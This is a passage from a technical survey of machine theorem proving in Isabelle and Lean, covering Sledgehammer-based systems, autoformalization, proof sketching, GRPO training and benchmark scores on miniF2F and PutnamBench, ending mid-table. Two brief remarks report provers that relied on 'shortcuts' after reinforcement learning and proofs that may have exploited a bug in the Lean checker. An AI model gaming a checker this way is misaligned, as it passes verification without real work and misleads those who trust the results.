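Suppose the goal is to show that 2 divides *a* whenever 4 does. Sledgehammer returns the line `by (meson dvd_trans even_numeral)`. The small Isabelle prover `meson` derives the goal from two library facts: that divisibility is transitive (`dvd_trans`) and that 4 is even (`even_numeral`).

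Sledgehammer proves 10.4% of the miniF2F test set when it is given each problem whole, with a limit of 120 seconds per problem. Trying 11 common tactics first raises this to 20.9%, which is similar to the 18.0% that a fixed list of tactics achieved in Lean.

Thor combines Sledgehammer with a language model of GPT-f's size that writes proofs one step at a time. Human proofs contain steps written by Sledgehammer, which are easy to recognize because they use one of three methods that people seldom type themselves. Thor's training data replaces each of these steps with a marker meaning "call Sledgehammer here", so the model learns when to call Sledgehammer but not which facts to cite. When the model produces the marker during a search, Thor runs Sledgehammer for up to 30 seconds.

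With one search of up to 300 model queries per problem, Thor proved 29.9% of the miniF2F test set. The model alone proved 24.2%, and combining its proofs with those from a separate run of Sledgehammer raised the total to 27.5%, so Thor solved at least six problems that neither had solved alone. The gain was larger on PISA, a set of theorems from the Archive of Formal Proofs, where Thor proved 57.0% and the separate runs 48.8%, probably because competition problems depend less on finding the right library fact. When the model was also trained to choose the facts, the PISA score fell slightly, to 55.4%.

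### Practice problems translated by a language model

Thor's result was almost the same as the 29.6% that Polu's team had reached by expert iteration, and the two methods could be combined. Polu's team had formalized its added practice problems by hand. In *Autoformalization with Large Language Models*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) instead used Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, to formalize problems.

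They took 3,908 problems from the MATH training set and added the final answer to each, which turned the question into a statement to prove. In one of their test examples, girls line up in rows of eight with seven left over, and the task is to find how many would be left over in rows of four. Codex correctly translated this into the statement that if *n* mod 8 = 7, then *n* mod 4 = 3.

Isabelle accepted 3,363 of the translations as well-formed. Thor proved 782 of them, and after training on those proofs it proved 1,011. Its miniF2F score rose from 29.9% to 34.0% after the first round of training and to 35.2% after the second.

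Wu's team checked 150 of Codex's translations by hand and found only 38 perfect. In one, Codex wrote `linear f` for "*f* is a linear function", as if Isabelle had a definition by that name. Such errors would ruin a benchmark but do less harm in problems used to train a prover. A false statement yields no proof to train on, and a proof of a true but mistranslated statement is still a correct proof. AlphaProof later relied on the same tolerance for mistranslations.

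### Draft, Sketch, and Prove

Wu's team translated only the problems. Draft, Sketch, and Prove (DSP) also uses the solutions, in three steps:

1. **Draft.** A person or a language model writes an informal proof.
2. **Sketch.** Codex reads the problem, the draft and the formal statement, together with three worked examples, and writes an outline in Isar. The outline states the intermediate claims but leaves their justifications blank. A comment before each claim repeats the matching part of the draft.
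3. **Prove.** For each gap, a program tries the 11 common tactics and then Sledgehammer. The attempt fails if any gap stays open.

The first problem of the first IMO, in 1959, asks for a proof that the fraction (21*n* + 4)/(14*n* + 3) is in lowest terms for every natural number *n*. In other words, the greatest common divisor (gcd) of the two numbers is 1. Google's Minerva, a language model trained on mathematical text, drafted a proof with Euclid's algorithm, which repeatedly divides one number by the other and keeps the remainder. DSP turned the draft into this formal proof:

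| Claim in the outline | What filled the gap |
|---|---|
| 21*n* + 4 = 1 · (14*n* + 3) + 7*n* + 1 | `auto`, a general-purpose tactic |
| 14*n* + 3 = 2 · (7*n* + 1) + 1 | `auto` |
| gcd(7*n* + 1, 1) = 1 | `auto` |
| gcd(21*n* + 4, 14*n* + 3) = 1 | Sledgehammer, citing about ten library facts |
| The theorem itself | `blast`, a tactic for logical reasoning |

For *n* = 1, the numbers are 25 and 17. Dividing 25 by 17 leaves a remainder of 8, and dividing 17 by 8 leaves a remainder of 1, so they have no common factor greater than 1. The fourth claim is the difficult one for a machine because the proof has to connect the two divisions to the gcd. Jiang and colleagues thought it very unlikely that either the language model or the automation could have finished this proof alone.

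DSP did not find a proof when it started from the human-written solution to the same problem. That solution writes the argument as a chain of equal gcds without showing the divisions, and Codex turned it into an outline that contained a false claim. A shorter, more elegant draft can be harder to turn into an Isabelle proof.

With 100 outlines per problem, DSP proved 39.3% of the miniF2F test set from human-written drafts and 38.9% from drafts by the largest Minerva model, a difference of one problem. With drafts by the smallest Minerva model, it proved 35.3%. With 200 outlines per problem, DSP proved 209 problems across the whole benchmark from Minerva's drafts and 203 from the human ones. Each problem had only one human draft but 100 different Minerva drafts.

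Jiang's team also tested the method with parts removed, using the human-written drafts. The score fell to 36.5% without the comments in the outline, to 34.0% without any informal proof, and to 30.3% without the automation, when Codex had to write complete proofs. Codex could plan many of these proofs but often could not supply the details.

The drafts did not have to be correct. The team read 50 Minerva drafts that had led to accepted formal proofs and found errors in 21, including five that just restated the conclusion. For 13 of the 21, the automation found a proof largely without the draft's help. For the other eight, Codex skipped the mistakes or corrected them while writing the outline. The formal proof is sound in all these cases, but it does not show that the draft was correct.

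### Getting more outlines to close

An outline fails if even one gap stays unproved, and the systems that followed DSP tried different ways to avoid this. *LEGO-Prover* (2023) keeps a store of lemmas that Isabelle has checked. Before writing a proof, ChatGPT breaks the draft into steps and proposes lemmas that would help. The system looks up similar lemmas in the store, and ChatGPT can copy them or use them as models for new ones. Meanwhile, a second process generalizes stored lemmas and tries to prove the ones ChatGPT proposed. The store grew to 22,532 lemmas, about 90% of them from this second process.

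With 100 attempts per problem, LEGO-Prover scored 50.0% from human-written drafts and 45.5% from model-written ones. The store accounts for only part of the gain. With 50 attempts on the validation half, the system scored 50.4% with the store and 47.1% without it. Retrieved lemmas contributed to about a quarter of the 135 successful proofs that the team examined, and about half of those proofs copied a lemma directly. The 100 attempts do not include the work of the second process.

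*Lyra* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) repairs failed outlines instead. GPT-4 often made a correct claim but chose a tactic too weak to prove it. For example, it tried to prove *x* = 19 · (*x* div 19) + 4 with the simplifier, Isabelle's rewriting tactic, when the arithmetic tactic `arith` would have worked. Lyra replaces the failed tactic with Sledgehammer or one of the 11 standard tactics. It also returns Isabelle's error messages to GPT-4, which revises each outline up to four times before starting over.

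Lyra scored 51.2% with human-written drafts and 200 attempts, counting each revision as an attempt. The same setup scored 42.6% without either correction, 45.9% with tactic replacement alone, and 43.0% with error messages alone. The messages seem to help mainly when the automation is strong enough to finish the revised outline. This is uncertain, because adding them to tactic replacement lowered the score from 55.3% to 54.9% on the validation half with GPT-4's own drafts.

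In *SubgoalXL*, Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) made the drafts themselves closer to formal proofs by replacing ordinary informal proofs with lists of subgoals, each matching an intermediate claim in Isabelle. They trained several copies of Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, over three rounds of a loop similar to expert iteration. The system scored 39.3% with 64 attempts per problem and 56.1% with 16,384. Half of the 16,384 attempts had a human-written proof to work from, but this made little difference. Those attempts scored 52.1% on their own, and the other half scored 52.5%.

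Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) did better with far fewer attempts in *ProofAug*. They observed that a rough outline leaves gaps too hard for the automation, while a detailed one gives the model more chances to make a mistake. ProofAug therefore has the model write a complete proof and removes only the parts that fail. If the automation cannot fill a gap, the program deletes the surrounding block and tries to prove the larger claim directly, falling back as far as the whole theorem. With a 7-billion-parameter model and one attempt per problem, ProofAug scored 36.5%, compared with 28.7% for DSP. With 100 attempts, the gain was smaller, from 49.2% to 52.5%.

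| System | Attempts per problem | miniF2F test in Isabelle |
|---|---|---|
| Sledgehammer with 11 tactics | 1 | 20.9% |
| Thor | 1 search, up to 300 queries | 29.9% |
| Thor trained on translated problems | 1 search | 35.2% |
| DSP | 100 | 39.3% (38.9% with model drafts) |
| LEGO-Prover | 100 | 50.0% (45.5% with model drafts) |
| Lyra | 200 | 51.2% (47.9% with model drafts) |
| SubgoalXL | 16,384 | 56.1% (52.5% without human proofs, 8,192 attempts) |
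| ProofAug, several prompting methods | about 1,400 | 61.9% |

The rows differ in more than method. A system that starts from a human-written solution is partly translating, which is easier than proving. LEGO-Prover used corrected versions of some statements, while DSP used the originals. Setup also affects scores. When Liu and colleagues reran DSP with their own model, prompts and Isabelle environment, it scored 49.2% with 100 attempts, ten points more than in the original paper. They also warn that reproducing their scores requires the same type of processor, presumably because a slower one would hit the time limits on Sledgehammer and the tactics.

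### Why attention moved to Lean

By late 2024, InternLM2.5-StepProver had reached 65.9% in Lean, well ahead of SubgoalXL. Researchers were also moving to Lean. In *IsaMini*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) counted 58 recent papers on AI theorem proving, of which only eight used Isabelle. A shortage of training material does not explain this, since Isabelle's libraries had about 5.4 million lines and Lean's mathlib about 1.2 million.

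Xu's team asked leading members of the Isabelle community, and researchers who had switched to Lean, what had gone wrong. The two main problems they named were that Isabelle lacked software for running many sessions in parallel for machine learning, and that Isar was hard for language models to learn. Isar imitates mathematical prose, so it uses words such as "also" and "moreover" that mean nearly the same in English but do different things in a proof. "Also" links a chain of equations or inequalities, while "moreover" collects facts for later use. Zhao and colleagues recorded about 1.5 million syntax errors in SubgoalXL's output, roughly twelve times as many as the next most common type of error.

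Xu's team addressed both problems by building the missing software and a simpler proof language, MiniLang, which replaces Isar's connecting words with named facts. A model writing MiniLang proved 69.1% of PISA theorems on the first attempt. By then, though, the largest projects were using Lean. Sledgehammer had probably also become less of an advantage as models got better at writing the detailed steps themselves. Training those models requires checking huge numbers of proofs, which is difficult if filling a single gap can take two minutes.

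Researchers have shown saturation only in Lean. AlphaProof's score on miniF2F and the full score on PutnamBench are both for the Lean statements. Among these systems, ProofAug has the highest Isabelle score on miniF2F, at 61.9%, or 66.0% with more attempts and corrected statements. A later system may have scored higher. On PutnamBench, DSP solved four problems in Isabelle in the 2024 tests by Tsoukalas and colleagues, which is the best Isabelle result for comparison with the Lean score.

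This is weak evidence that the problems are harder in Isabelle. ProofAug used an off-the-shelf model with 7 billion parameters, without further training. A fair comparison would test a current system in both languages with a similar budget. General-purpose models can work in Isabelle. *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026) describes AI agents that edit Isabelle files, search for facts and call Sledgehammer to formalize results about programming languages.

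## Writing whole proofs and learning from the checker

By 2025 the leading open provers in Lean wrote whole proofs instead of searching tactic by tactic. The model then has no access to the proof state, so it has to predict which goals each tactic leaves, and a wrong prediction usually breaks the rest of the proof. A model that gets each tactic right 98% of the time would finish a 10-tactic proof 82% of the time, but a 100-tactic proof only 13% of the time.

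Most of these provers are trained in a similar way. Their developers translate a large collection of math problems from natural language into Lean. They then run expert iteration, in which the model repeatedly attempts the problems and is fine-tuned (trained further) on the proofs that Lean accepts. Many also add reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rejected proofs as well.

### DeepSeek-Prover and its translated problems

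The Chinese company DeepSeek applied this method on a large scale. *DeepSeek-Prover* (Xin, Guo and colleagues, 2024) started with 869,659 problems from online exercises, exams and competitions, and used a 7-billion-parameter model to translate them into Lean.

Many translations were trivial or meaningless, so the team dropped statements that the model gave either of the two lowest grades on a five-point scale. The team also dropped statements whose assumptions the model could prove contradictory. One translation assumed that every complex number *z* satisfies *z*² = −1, which fails for *z* = 1. Any conclusion follows from a false assumption, so a proof of that statement would have been worthless as training material. After filtering, 712,073 statements remained.

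At least a fifth of the translated statements were still false. Like AlphaProof, the prover tried both to prove and to disprove each statement, and the team added both kinds of proof to the training data. They then fine-tuned the model and repeated the cycle, including the translation, until the gains became marginal. The final dataset contained 8 million statements with proofs.

With 128 attempts per problem, the score on the miniF2F test set rose from 34.0% to 46.3% over four repetitions. The source of the proofs seems to have mattered, since training on mathlib alone gave 31.2% and training on translated competition problems gave 42.6%, although the translated set was also 13 times larger. The number of proofs had less effect. In a separate test, training on 100,000 of the new proofs gave 37.7%, and training on all 8 million gave 40.2%.

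### The checker's verdict as a reward

Fine-tuning on accepted proofs ignores failed attempts, which are most of a prover's output on hard problems. The next version, *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (Xin, Ren and colleagues, 2024), added reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 if it does not. It used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm DeepSeek had introduced earlier that year for informal mathematics.

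For each theorem *x*, the model samples a group of *G* proofs *y*₁, …, *y*_G, and Lean gives them the rewards *r*₁, …, *r*_G. GRPO then gives each proof an advantage, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Without two safeguards described below, the update moves the model's parameters θ in the direction

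(1/*G*) · Σ_i A_i · ∇ log π_θ(y_i | x),

where π_θ(y_i | x) is the probability that the model gives to the proof y_i. The gradient ∇ is the direction in parameter space that raises this probability fastest. A proof with a positive advantage becomes more probable, and one with a negative advantage becomes less probable. The safeguards limit the size of each update and penalize the model for drifting too far from its fine-tuned version. GRPO needs no critic, because the group's average takes its place.

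DeepSeek used groups of 32, for which the formula gives these advantages:

| Proofs accepted out of 32 | Average reward | Advantage of each accepted proof | Advantage of each rejected proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | | 0 |
| 1 | 0.03 | +5.57 | −0.18 |
| 8 | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 16 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 31 | 0.97 | +0.18 | −5.57 |
| 32 | 1 | 0 | |

If all 32 proofs fail or all 32 succeed, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so programs add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) The reward then does not change the model, however much computing the samples took. Very hard problems are nearly as unhelpful as impossible ones. If the model proves a theorem once in a thousand attempts, 97% of its groups of 32 will contain no accepted proof.

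DeepSeek's researchers therefore trained only on the roughly 4,500 theorems that the fine-tuned model proved some of the time. With 128 attempts, the miniF2F score rose slightly, from 50.4% to 51.6%. With 102,400 attempts, the model reached 60.2%.

V1.5 could also recover from errors. When Lean rejects a proof, the program cuts the proof off at the first error, adds the true proof state as a comment, and has the model continue from there. Combining this with a tree search gave the system its best score, 63.5%.

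### Subgoals as training data

A prover that always fails on a hard theorem might still prove parts of it. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) used this to generate training data with a method like Draft, Sketch, and Prove. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model, thinks through the problem in words and writes a Lean outline in which each intermediate claim has `sorry` in place of a proof. A prover with 7 billion parameters then tries to fill these gaps, as Sledgehammer did in Isabelle.

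Suppose the theorem is that 6 divides *n*³ − *n* for every integer *n*. The subgoals in a proof outline might be that 2 divides *n*³ − *n*, that 3 does, and finally that 6 does. The last subgoal is easy to prove if the first two are assumed, but otherwise it is as hard as the theorem. Ren's team turned each subgoal into two practice statements, one with the earlier subgoals as assumptions and one without, which gave the prover problems of intermediate difficulty.

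The outlines also supplied examples of reasoning. For several hundred problems, the small prover could not prove the theorem directly but could prove every subgoal. The team combined these subgoal proofs into complete proofs and placed DeepSeek-V3's reasoning before each one. They used these examples to train a model with 671 billion parameters to plan a proof in words before writing it, then trained it further with GRPO, using 256 problems per round and 32 proofs per problem. Early on, the model's proofs often departed from its plans, so the team added a penalty for leaving out planned claims.

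The model proved 82.4% of the miniF2F test problems with 32 attempts per problem and 88.9% with 8,192. A version with 7 billion parameters proved 75.6% and 82.0% with the same numbers of attempts. Both could also write a proof directly, without reasoning first, but the large model did much worse that way. Long reasoning was a better use of computing than more attempts. With reasoning, the large model averaged 6,752 tokens (word fragments) per attempt and scored 82.4% with 32 attempts, or about 216,000 tokens per problem. Without reasoning, it averaged 762 tokens per attempt and scored 76.7% with 1,024 attempts, or about 780,000 tokens per problem.

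### Kimina-Prover

The Numina and Kimi teams had released another prover of this kind earlier that month. *Kimina-Prover Preview* (2025) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that alternates between informal reasoning and fragments of Lean before it writes the final proof. DeepSeek had turned informal plans into formal proofs. The Kimina team instead started with about 20,000 problems that already had solutions in both English and Lean, and had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write reasoning that might connect the two.

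In reinforcement learning, the model attempted 1,000 problems per round, eight times each. The team's update formula differs from GRPO but also compares each reward with an average, so a group of identical results again gives no useful signal. To keep the reasoning relevant to the proof, the team accepted an output only if at least 60% of its final Lean code had already appeared in the reasoning. Early training tended to destroy this format because updates from failed proofs pushed the model away from it, so the team discarded about half of those updates at random.

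During training, the average output grew from about 2,500 tokens to more than 10,000, and the score with 32 attempts rose from 61.8% to 68.9%. The final model scored 80.7% with 8,192 attempts. A 7-billion-parameter version distilled from the large model's outputs scored 63.1% with 32 attempts and 70.8% with 1,024.

Model size had made almost no difference for the older Llemma, but it mattered for Kimina-Prover over many attempts. The 72-billion-parameter version was 0.4 points ahead of the 7-billion one with one attempt and 7.1 points ahead with 1,024. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 shows the same pattern, with a gap of 3.3 points at one attempt and 6.9 at 8,192. A plausible reason is that larger models can generate a wider range of proof approaches, and the extra ones appear only over many attempts.

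Long reasoning also reduced the computing power needed for checking. The Kimina team needed 640 processor cores for Lean during training, compared with 9,600 for Lample's tree search, because the model wrote proofs so slowly that Lean could easily keep up.

### Inventing new problems

A program can learn chess by playing against itself, since its opponent improves at the same rate. A prover has no opponent, so Polu and colleagues offered their varied practice statements as a substitute. In *STP* (Self-play Theorem Prover), Dong and Ma (2025) went further and had the model write the statements itself.

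As a conjecturer, the model proposes new theorems, often variants of known ones. As a prover, it attempts both these and the original training statements. The conjecturer trains on its earlier proposals that the prover could barely prove, so its proposals should get harder as the prover improves. *STP* proved 28.5% of the statements in Lean Workbook, a collection of about 140,000 translated problems, compared with 13.1% for ordinary expert iteration. On miniF2F, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 65.0% with 3,200 attempts and 67.6% with 25,600.

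*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) points out that the two roles cooperate, unlike the players in a game. As a result, nothing ensures that the new problems are worth solving. According to *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), a conjecturer rewarded only for how hard its problems are to solve eventually produces artificially complicated ones, and learning levels off.

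### Goedel-Prover

In *Goedel-Prover*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025), a group led from Princeton University, returned to translated problems but used far more of them than DeepSeek had begun with. They assembled 1.78 million formal statements. They trained two translators with different styles, because a prover may succeed on one version of a problem and fail on another with the same meaning. They then ran eight rounds of expert iteration, generating 16 attempted proofs per statement in each round. In each round, writing about 28 million proofs took six hours on 64 GPUs, and checking them took another ten hours on 8,000 processors.

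The resulting 7-billion-parameter model, Goedel-Prover, scored 57.6% with 32 attempts, compared with 50.0% for DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5. Both started from the same base model, and Goedel-Prover used no reinforcement learning of its own. The additional practice statements apparently raised the score more than DeepSeek's reinforcement learning did, although the first round of proofs came from DeepSeek's finished model. With 25,600 attempts, Goedel-Prover reached 64.7%.

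Lin's team also added reinforcement learning. It raised the score with 32 attempts to just over 60%, but the resulting models relied on "shortcuts" and gained less from further attempts. By contrast, DeepSeek's researchers had reported that V1.5's gain from reinforcement learning held up at every number of attempts, which they took as a sign of real new ability. The effect probably depends on the training problems and on how long training lasts.

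The second version has 8 or 32 billion parameters and writes long reasoning before its proofs. Its first training proofs came from DeepSeek-Prover-V2, so its small size is partly an inheritance from a much larger model. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Goedel-Prover-V2*, made three main additions:

- **Graded problems.** When the prover fails, a Lean command called `extract_goal` turns the unfinished goals of the attempt into new, usually easier, statements. A general-purpose model also writes simpler versions of unsolved problems and harder versions of solved ones. For reinforcement learning, the team kept only the problems that the model solved at least once but no more than 75% of the time.
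- **Correction from compiler errors.** After a failed attempt, the model receives Lean's error messages and its own earlier reasoning, and writes a revised proof. Half of the reinforcement learning is practice at this.
- **Model averaging.** The team mixes the parameters of the trained model, θ, with those of the model it started from, θ₀, to get (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ, with α between 0 and 1.

Averaging with the earlier model restores some of the variety lost late in training, when the model became more likely to succeed on a single attempt (pass@1) but less likely to succeed at least once in 32 (pass@32). For example, a model that always proves the same half of the problems would score 50% on both measures, while one with a 20% chance on every problem would score 20% at pass@1 but 99.9% at pass@32. Lin's team found that pass@32 was highest at an intermediate mixture of the earlier and later models.

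With 32 attempts, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 84.6%, slightly above the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and the 32-billion-parameter model scored 88.1%. Two rounds of correction raised the larger model's score to 90.4%. With up to five rounds and a longer memory, it averaged 92.7%, above the 92.2% it scored with 8,192 separate attempts. Correction works much less well if the model is told only that its proof failed, without the error messages.

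### Returns to repeated sampling

All these systems score higher with more attempts, but each further point costs more than the last. These are miniF2F test scores for single attempts at a proof, without correction:

| System | Parameters | *k* = 1 | *k* = 32 | *k* = 1,024 | *k* = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover Preview | 72 billion | 52.9% | 68.9% | 77.9% | 80.7% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 7 billion | 58.6% | 75.6% | 79.9% | 82.0% |
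| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 671 billion | 61.9% | 82.4% | 86.6% | 88.9% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 8 billion | | 84.6% | 87.9% | 90.2% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 32 billion | | 88.1% | 91.8% | 92.2% |

For the large DeepSeek model, each doubling of the attempts per problem added 4.1 points on average up to 32 attempts, and about 0.8 after that. The 32-billion-parameter Goedel model gained 1.7 points when the attempts doubled from 32 to 64, and nothing when they doubled from 4,096 to 8,192. Going from 32 attempts to 8,192 let it solve ten more problems, but it had to write about 2 million proofs instead of about 8,000.

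The curves flatten because problems differ so much in difficulty. If the model proves a problem one time in five, it is almost certain to prove it within 32 attempts. If it proves a problem one time in a thousand, it has a 3% chance within 32 attempts and a 64% chance within 1,024. At one time in a million, even 8,192 attempts give less than a 1% chance. Once the easier problems are proved, each doubling of the attempts adds only problems that are slightly harder.

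The first DeepSeek-Prover is an extreme example of how little extra attempts can help. It scored 46.3% with 64 attempts and 50.0% with 65,536, a gain of less than 0.4 points per doubling. Better training raised scores far more. Goedel-Prover-V2's 8-billion-parameter model scores 84.6% with only 32 attempts.

### Why PutnamBench remained hard

By mid-2025 these systems were close to saturating miniF2F, but they could prove only a small part of PutnamBench, which then had about 650 problems in Lean:

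| System | Parameters | miniF2F test (*k*) | PutnamBench problems solved (*k*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover | 7 billion | 64.7% (25,600) | 7 (512) |
| Self-play Theorem Prover | 7 billion | 67.6% (25,600) | 8 (3,200) |
| Kimina-Prover Preview, distilled | 7 billion | 70.8% (1,024) | 10 (192) |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 671 billion | 88.9% (8,192) | 47 (1,024) |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 with correction | 32 billion | 92.6% (1,024) | 86 (184) |

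The PutnamBench counts come from the comparison by Lin and colleagues, though Ren and colleagues reported 49 for their own model. The miniF2F scores are not all strictly comparable either, because the Kimina, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Goedel-Prover-V2 teams used versions with some faulty statements corrected.

Part of the gap exists because miniF2F includes many easy problems and PutnamBench does not. The large DeepSeek model proved 128 of the 130 miniF2F test problems from the MATH dataset but only 10 of the 20 from the IMO.

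Another part comes from the library, because Putnam problems cover more of mathematics and so require a prover to know more of mathlib's definitions and exact theorem names. *REAL-Prover* (2025) notes that miniF2F problems often need few theorems from mathlib. In its tests, a tool for finding library theorems raised the score on one undergraduate benchmark from 44.7% to 56.7%, but on another only from 22.6% to 23.7%. DeepSeek-Prover-V2's results on ProofNet, a set of exercises from undergraduate textbooks, also suggest that the subject matter is itself an obstacle. With 1,024 attempts, the model proved 37.1% of ProofNet and 86.6% of miniF2F. Textbook exercises are usually easier than Putnam problems, but most of the model's training problems were at high-school level.

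Putnam proofs also tend to be long, so errors add up when a model writes the whole proof at once. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 could write at most 2,048 tokens, too few for many of these proofs. Goedel-Prover-V2 could write 30,000, but Lean would still accept its final proof only if every line was correct. With 32 attempts per problem, two rounds of correction raised the number of PutnamBench problems it solved from 43 to 57. The same correction added about two percentage points on miniF2F, where there was much less room to improve.

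A long proof also needs a plan. Reasoning before the proof raised the large DeepSeek model's PutnamBench total from 16 to 49 with 1,024 attempts, and its miniF2F score from 76.7% to 86.6%. The 7-billion-parameter version solved more Putnam problems without reasoning (23) than with it (11). This is weak evidence against planning, because many of the extra proofs used the same unusual library functions and may have exploited a bug in the checker.

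More sampling could not have made up the difference. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 22 Putnam problems with 32 attempts, 33 with 128 and 49 with 1,024, so each doubling of the attempts added between five and six problems on average. At that rate, solving the whole benchmark would have taken more than a hundred further doublings.

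## Splitting a proof into lemmas and repairing it

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Goedel-Prover-V2 wrote each proof in one piece, with at most a few rounds of correction. Between July and December 2025, new systems split hard theorems into lemmas, proved the lemmas separately and used failed attempts to revise the proof plan. The best miniF2F score rose to 99.6%, and the best PutnamBench total rose from 86 solved problems to 580.

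The idea goes back to Draft, Sketch, and Prove, but a DSP outline failed as soon as one gap stayed open. The newer systems can repair the failed step, split it again or write a different plan:

```
prove(S, depth):
    repeat a few times:
        write a proof of S, or revise the last one using Lean's errors
        if Lean accepts it: return the proof
    if depth = maximum depth: return FAILURE

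    feedback ← nothing
    repeat a few times:
        plan   ← an informal proof of S that takes account of feedback
        sketch ← formal lemmas L1, ..., Ln and a proof of S that uses them
        if Lean rejects the sketch (with "sorry" as each lemma's proof):
            feedback ← Lean's errors; try the next plan
        if some lemma looks false:
            feedback ← the reason; try the next plan
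        for each lemma Li:
            Pi ← prove(Li, depth + 1)
        if every lemma has a proof:
            return P1, ..., Pn, followed by the sketch's proof of S
        feedback ← the list of proved and unproved lemmas
    return FAILURE
```

When Lean accepts a sketch, the theorem follows from the lemmas, but some of the lemmas may be false. A bad plan can therefore waste computation, but Lean still checks the assembled proof.

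Varambally, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Hilbert*, give an example from miniF2F. The theorem is that if *n* is a positive integer and 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/7 + 1/*n* is also an integer, then *n* = 42. Their system, Hilbert, split the proof roughly like this:

| Step | Why it holds |
|---|---|
| The sum equals (41*n* + 42)/(42*n*) | Common denominator |
| 42*n* divides 41*n* + 42 | The sum is an integer |
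| If 41*n* + 42 = *k* · 42*n*, then *k* = 1 | *k* = 0 makes the right side zero, and *k* ≥ 2 makes it at least 84*n*, which is too large |
| *n* = 42 | With *k* = 1, the equation becomes 41*n* + 42 = 42*n* |

The largest DeepSeek-Prover-V2 model had failed on this problem in more than 8,000 attempts. Hilbert proved it after splitting it once.

### Ten lemmas and ten attempts

Suppose a proof needs ten lemmas, and a model proves each one with probability 1/2 per attempt, independently of the others. An attempt at the whole proof succeeds only if all ten lemmas are proved, which has a probability of (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024. Ten such attempts have about a 1% chance of producing at least one complete proof.

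The same amount of writing would allow ten attempts at each lemma. Each lemma then has a 1 in 1,024 chance of staying unproved, so the chance of proving all ten is (1 − 1/1,024)^10, or 99%. This chance is higher because the system keeps each lemma it proves, whereas the correct parts of a whole proof are lost when the attempt fails.

For *n* lemmas, *k* attempts and a success probability *p*, the chances are:

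- whole proof: 1 − (1 − *p*^*n*)^*k*
- separate lemmas: (1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*)^*n*

A bad split can remove this advantage. Suppose nine of the ten lemmas are trivial and the tenth is as hard as the theorem, with a 1 in 1,024 chance of success per attempt. Ten attempts at each lemma then prove the theorem about 1% of the time, the same as ten attempts at the whole proof. Using the trivial lemmas' spare attempts on the hard one raises the chance only to 8.5%.

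A false lemma is worse than a hard one, because no number of attempts can prove it. If each lemma independently has a 10% chance of being false, only about 35% of ten-lemma plans can work. Splitting a proof into more lemmas makes each one easier to prove but gives the system more chances to misstate one.

Statements are easy to get wrong in Lean. The identity (*a* − *b*) + *b* = *a* holds for ordinary numbers but fails for Lean's natural numbers when *a* is smaller than *b*, because subtraction stops at zero. For example, 2 − 3 = 0, so (2 − 3) + 3 is 3, not 2. Varambally and colleagues list this behaviour and missing assumptions among the common faults in lemmas.

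The example also assumes attempts are independent. A model often repeats its mistakes, so the real advantage of separate lemmas is probably smaller than 99% against 1%.

### Repairing a proof instead of starting again

ByteDance's Delta Prover uses Google's standard Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no extra training in Lean. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report in *Solving Formal Math Problems by Decomposition and Iterative Reflection* that Gemini alone proved 49.1% of the miniF2F test set with 16,384 separate attempts per problem. Delta Prover proved 95.9%, using at most 16,384 calls to the model for each problem it solved.

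The system first prompts Gemini for a complete proof. The prompt explains Lean 4's formatting rules and the main automatic tactics, and includes an instruction not to use Lean 3 code. If Lean rejects the proof, Gemini receives the failed version, the error message and the goals at the point of failure. Gemini often cites the right theorem under the wrong mathlib name, so the system also looks up similar theorems when the error involves an unknown name.

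A system with a fixed budget of 1,024 calls can make more repairs per start only by making fewer fresh starts. Accuracy generally rose with the number of repairs per start, although Zhou and colleagues had expected a trade-off because fresh starts explore more ideas.

ByteDance's own specialized prover gives similar evidence. Chen, Gu and colleagues (2025) report in *Seed-Prover* that their model proved Problem 2 of the 2022 IMO within a budget of 64 to 256 proofs when it could revise them, but needed 8,192 attempts without revision.

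If repair fails, Delta Prover splits the problem. Gemini writes an informal plan and then a sketch in a small extension of Lean that the team built for this purpose. Its commands introduce assumptions, define objects and state subproblems, and a final command joins the finished proofs into ordinary Lean code. The repair loop works on each subproblem separately. If some remain unsolved, Gemini receives a list of them and rewrites the sketch. Delta Prover does not split the subproblems further.

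Problem 1 of the 2019 IMO asks for all functions *f* from the integers to the integers such that *f*(2*a*) + 2*f*(*b*) = *f*(*f*(*a* + *b*)) for all *a* and *b*. Repair alone did not find a proof within 1,024 calls. When Delta Prover split the problem into 83 subproblems, it solved them with an average of four calls each, about 332 in total. This comparison covers only one problem, and Zhou's team did not measure how much splitting added across the whole benchmark or report a PutnamBench score.

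### Building up a store of lemmas

Seed-Prover first writes separate lemmas and then a theorem that cites them, whereas earlier provers put intermediate steps inside the main proof. The team illustrates the format with a proof that 1 + 2 = 3, in which one lemma states that 1 + 1 = 2, another states that 1 + (1 + 1) = 3, and the theorem follows from the two. Lean can check each lemma separately, and a later attempt can reuse any that passed.

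The team trained the model by reinforcement learning with the same 1-or-0 reward as DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, plus a penalty for skipping the lemmas. The training prompts included random combinations of informal proofs, proved lemmas, failed attempts and error messages. This was practice for the search, which supplies the same kinds of material. The search has three budgets:

| Budget | Method | PutnamBench |
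|---|---|---|
| Light | Makes 8 to 16 separate attempts and revises each up to 8 to 16 times, which takes one or two hours | 201 of 657 |
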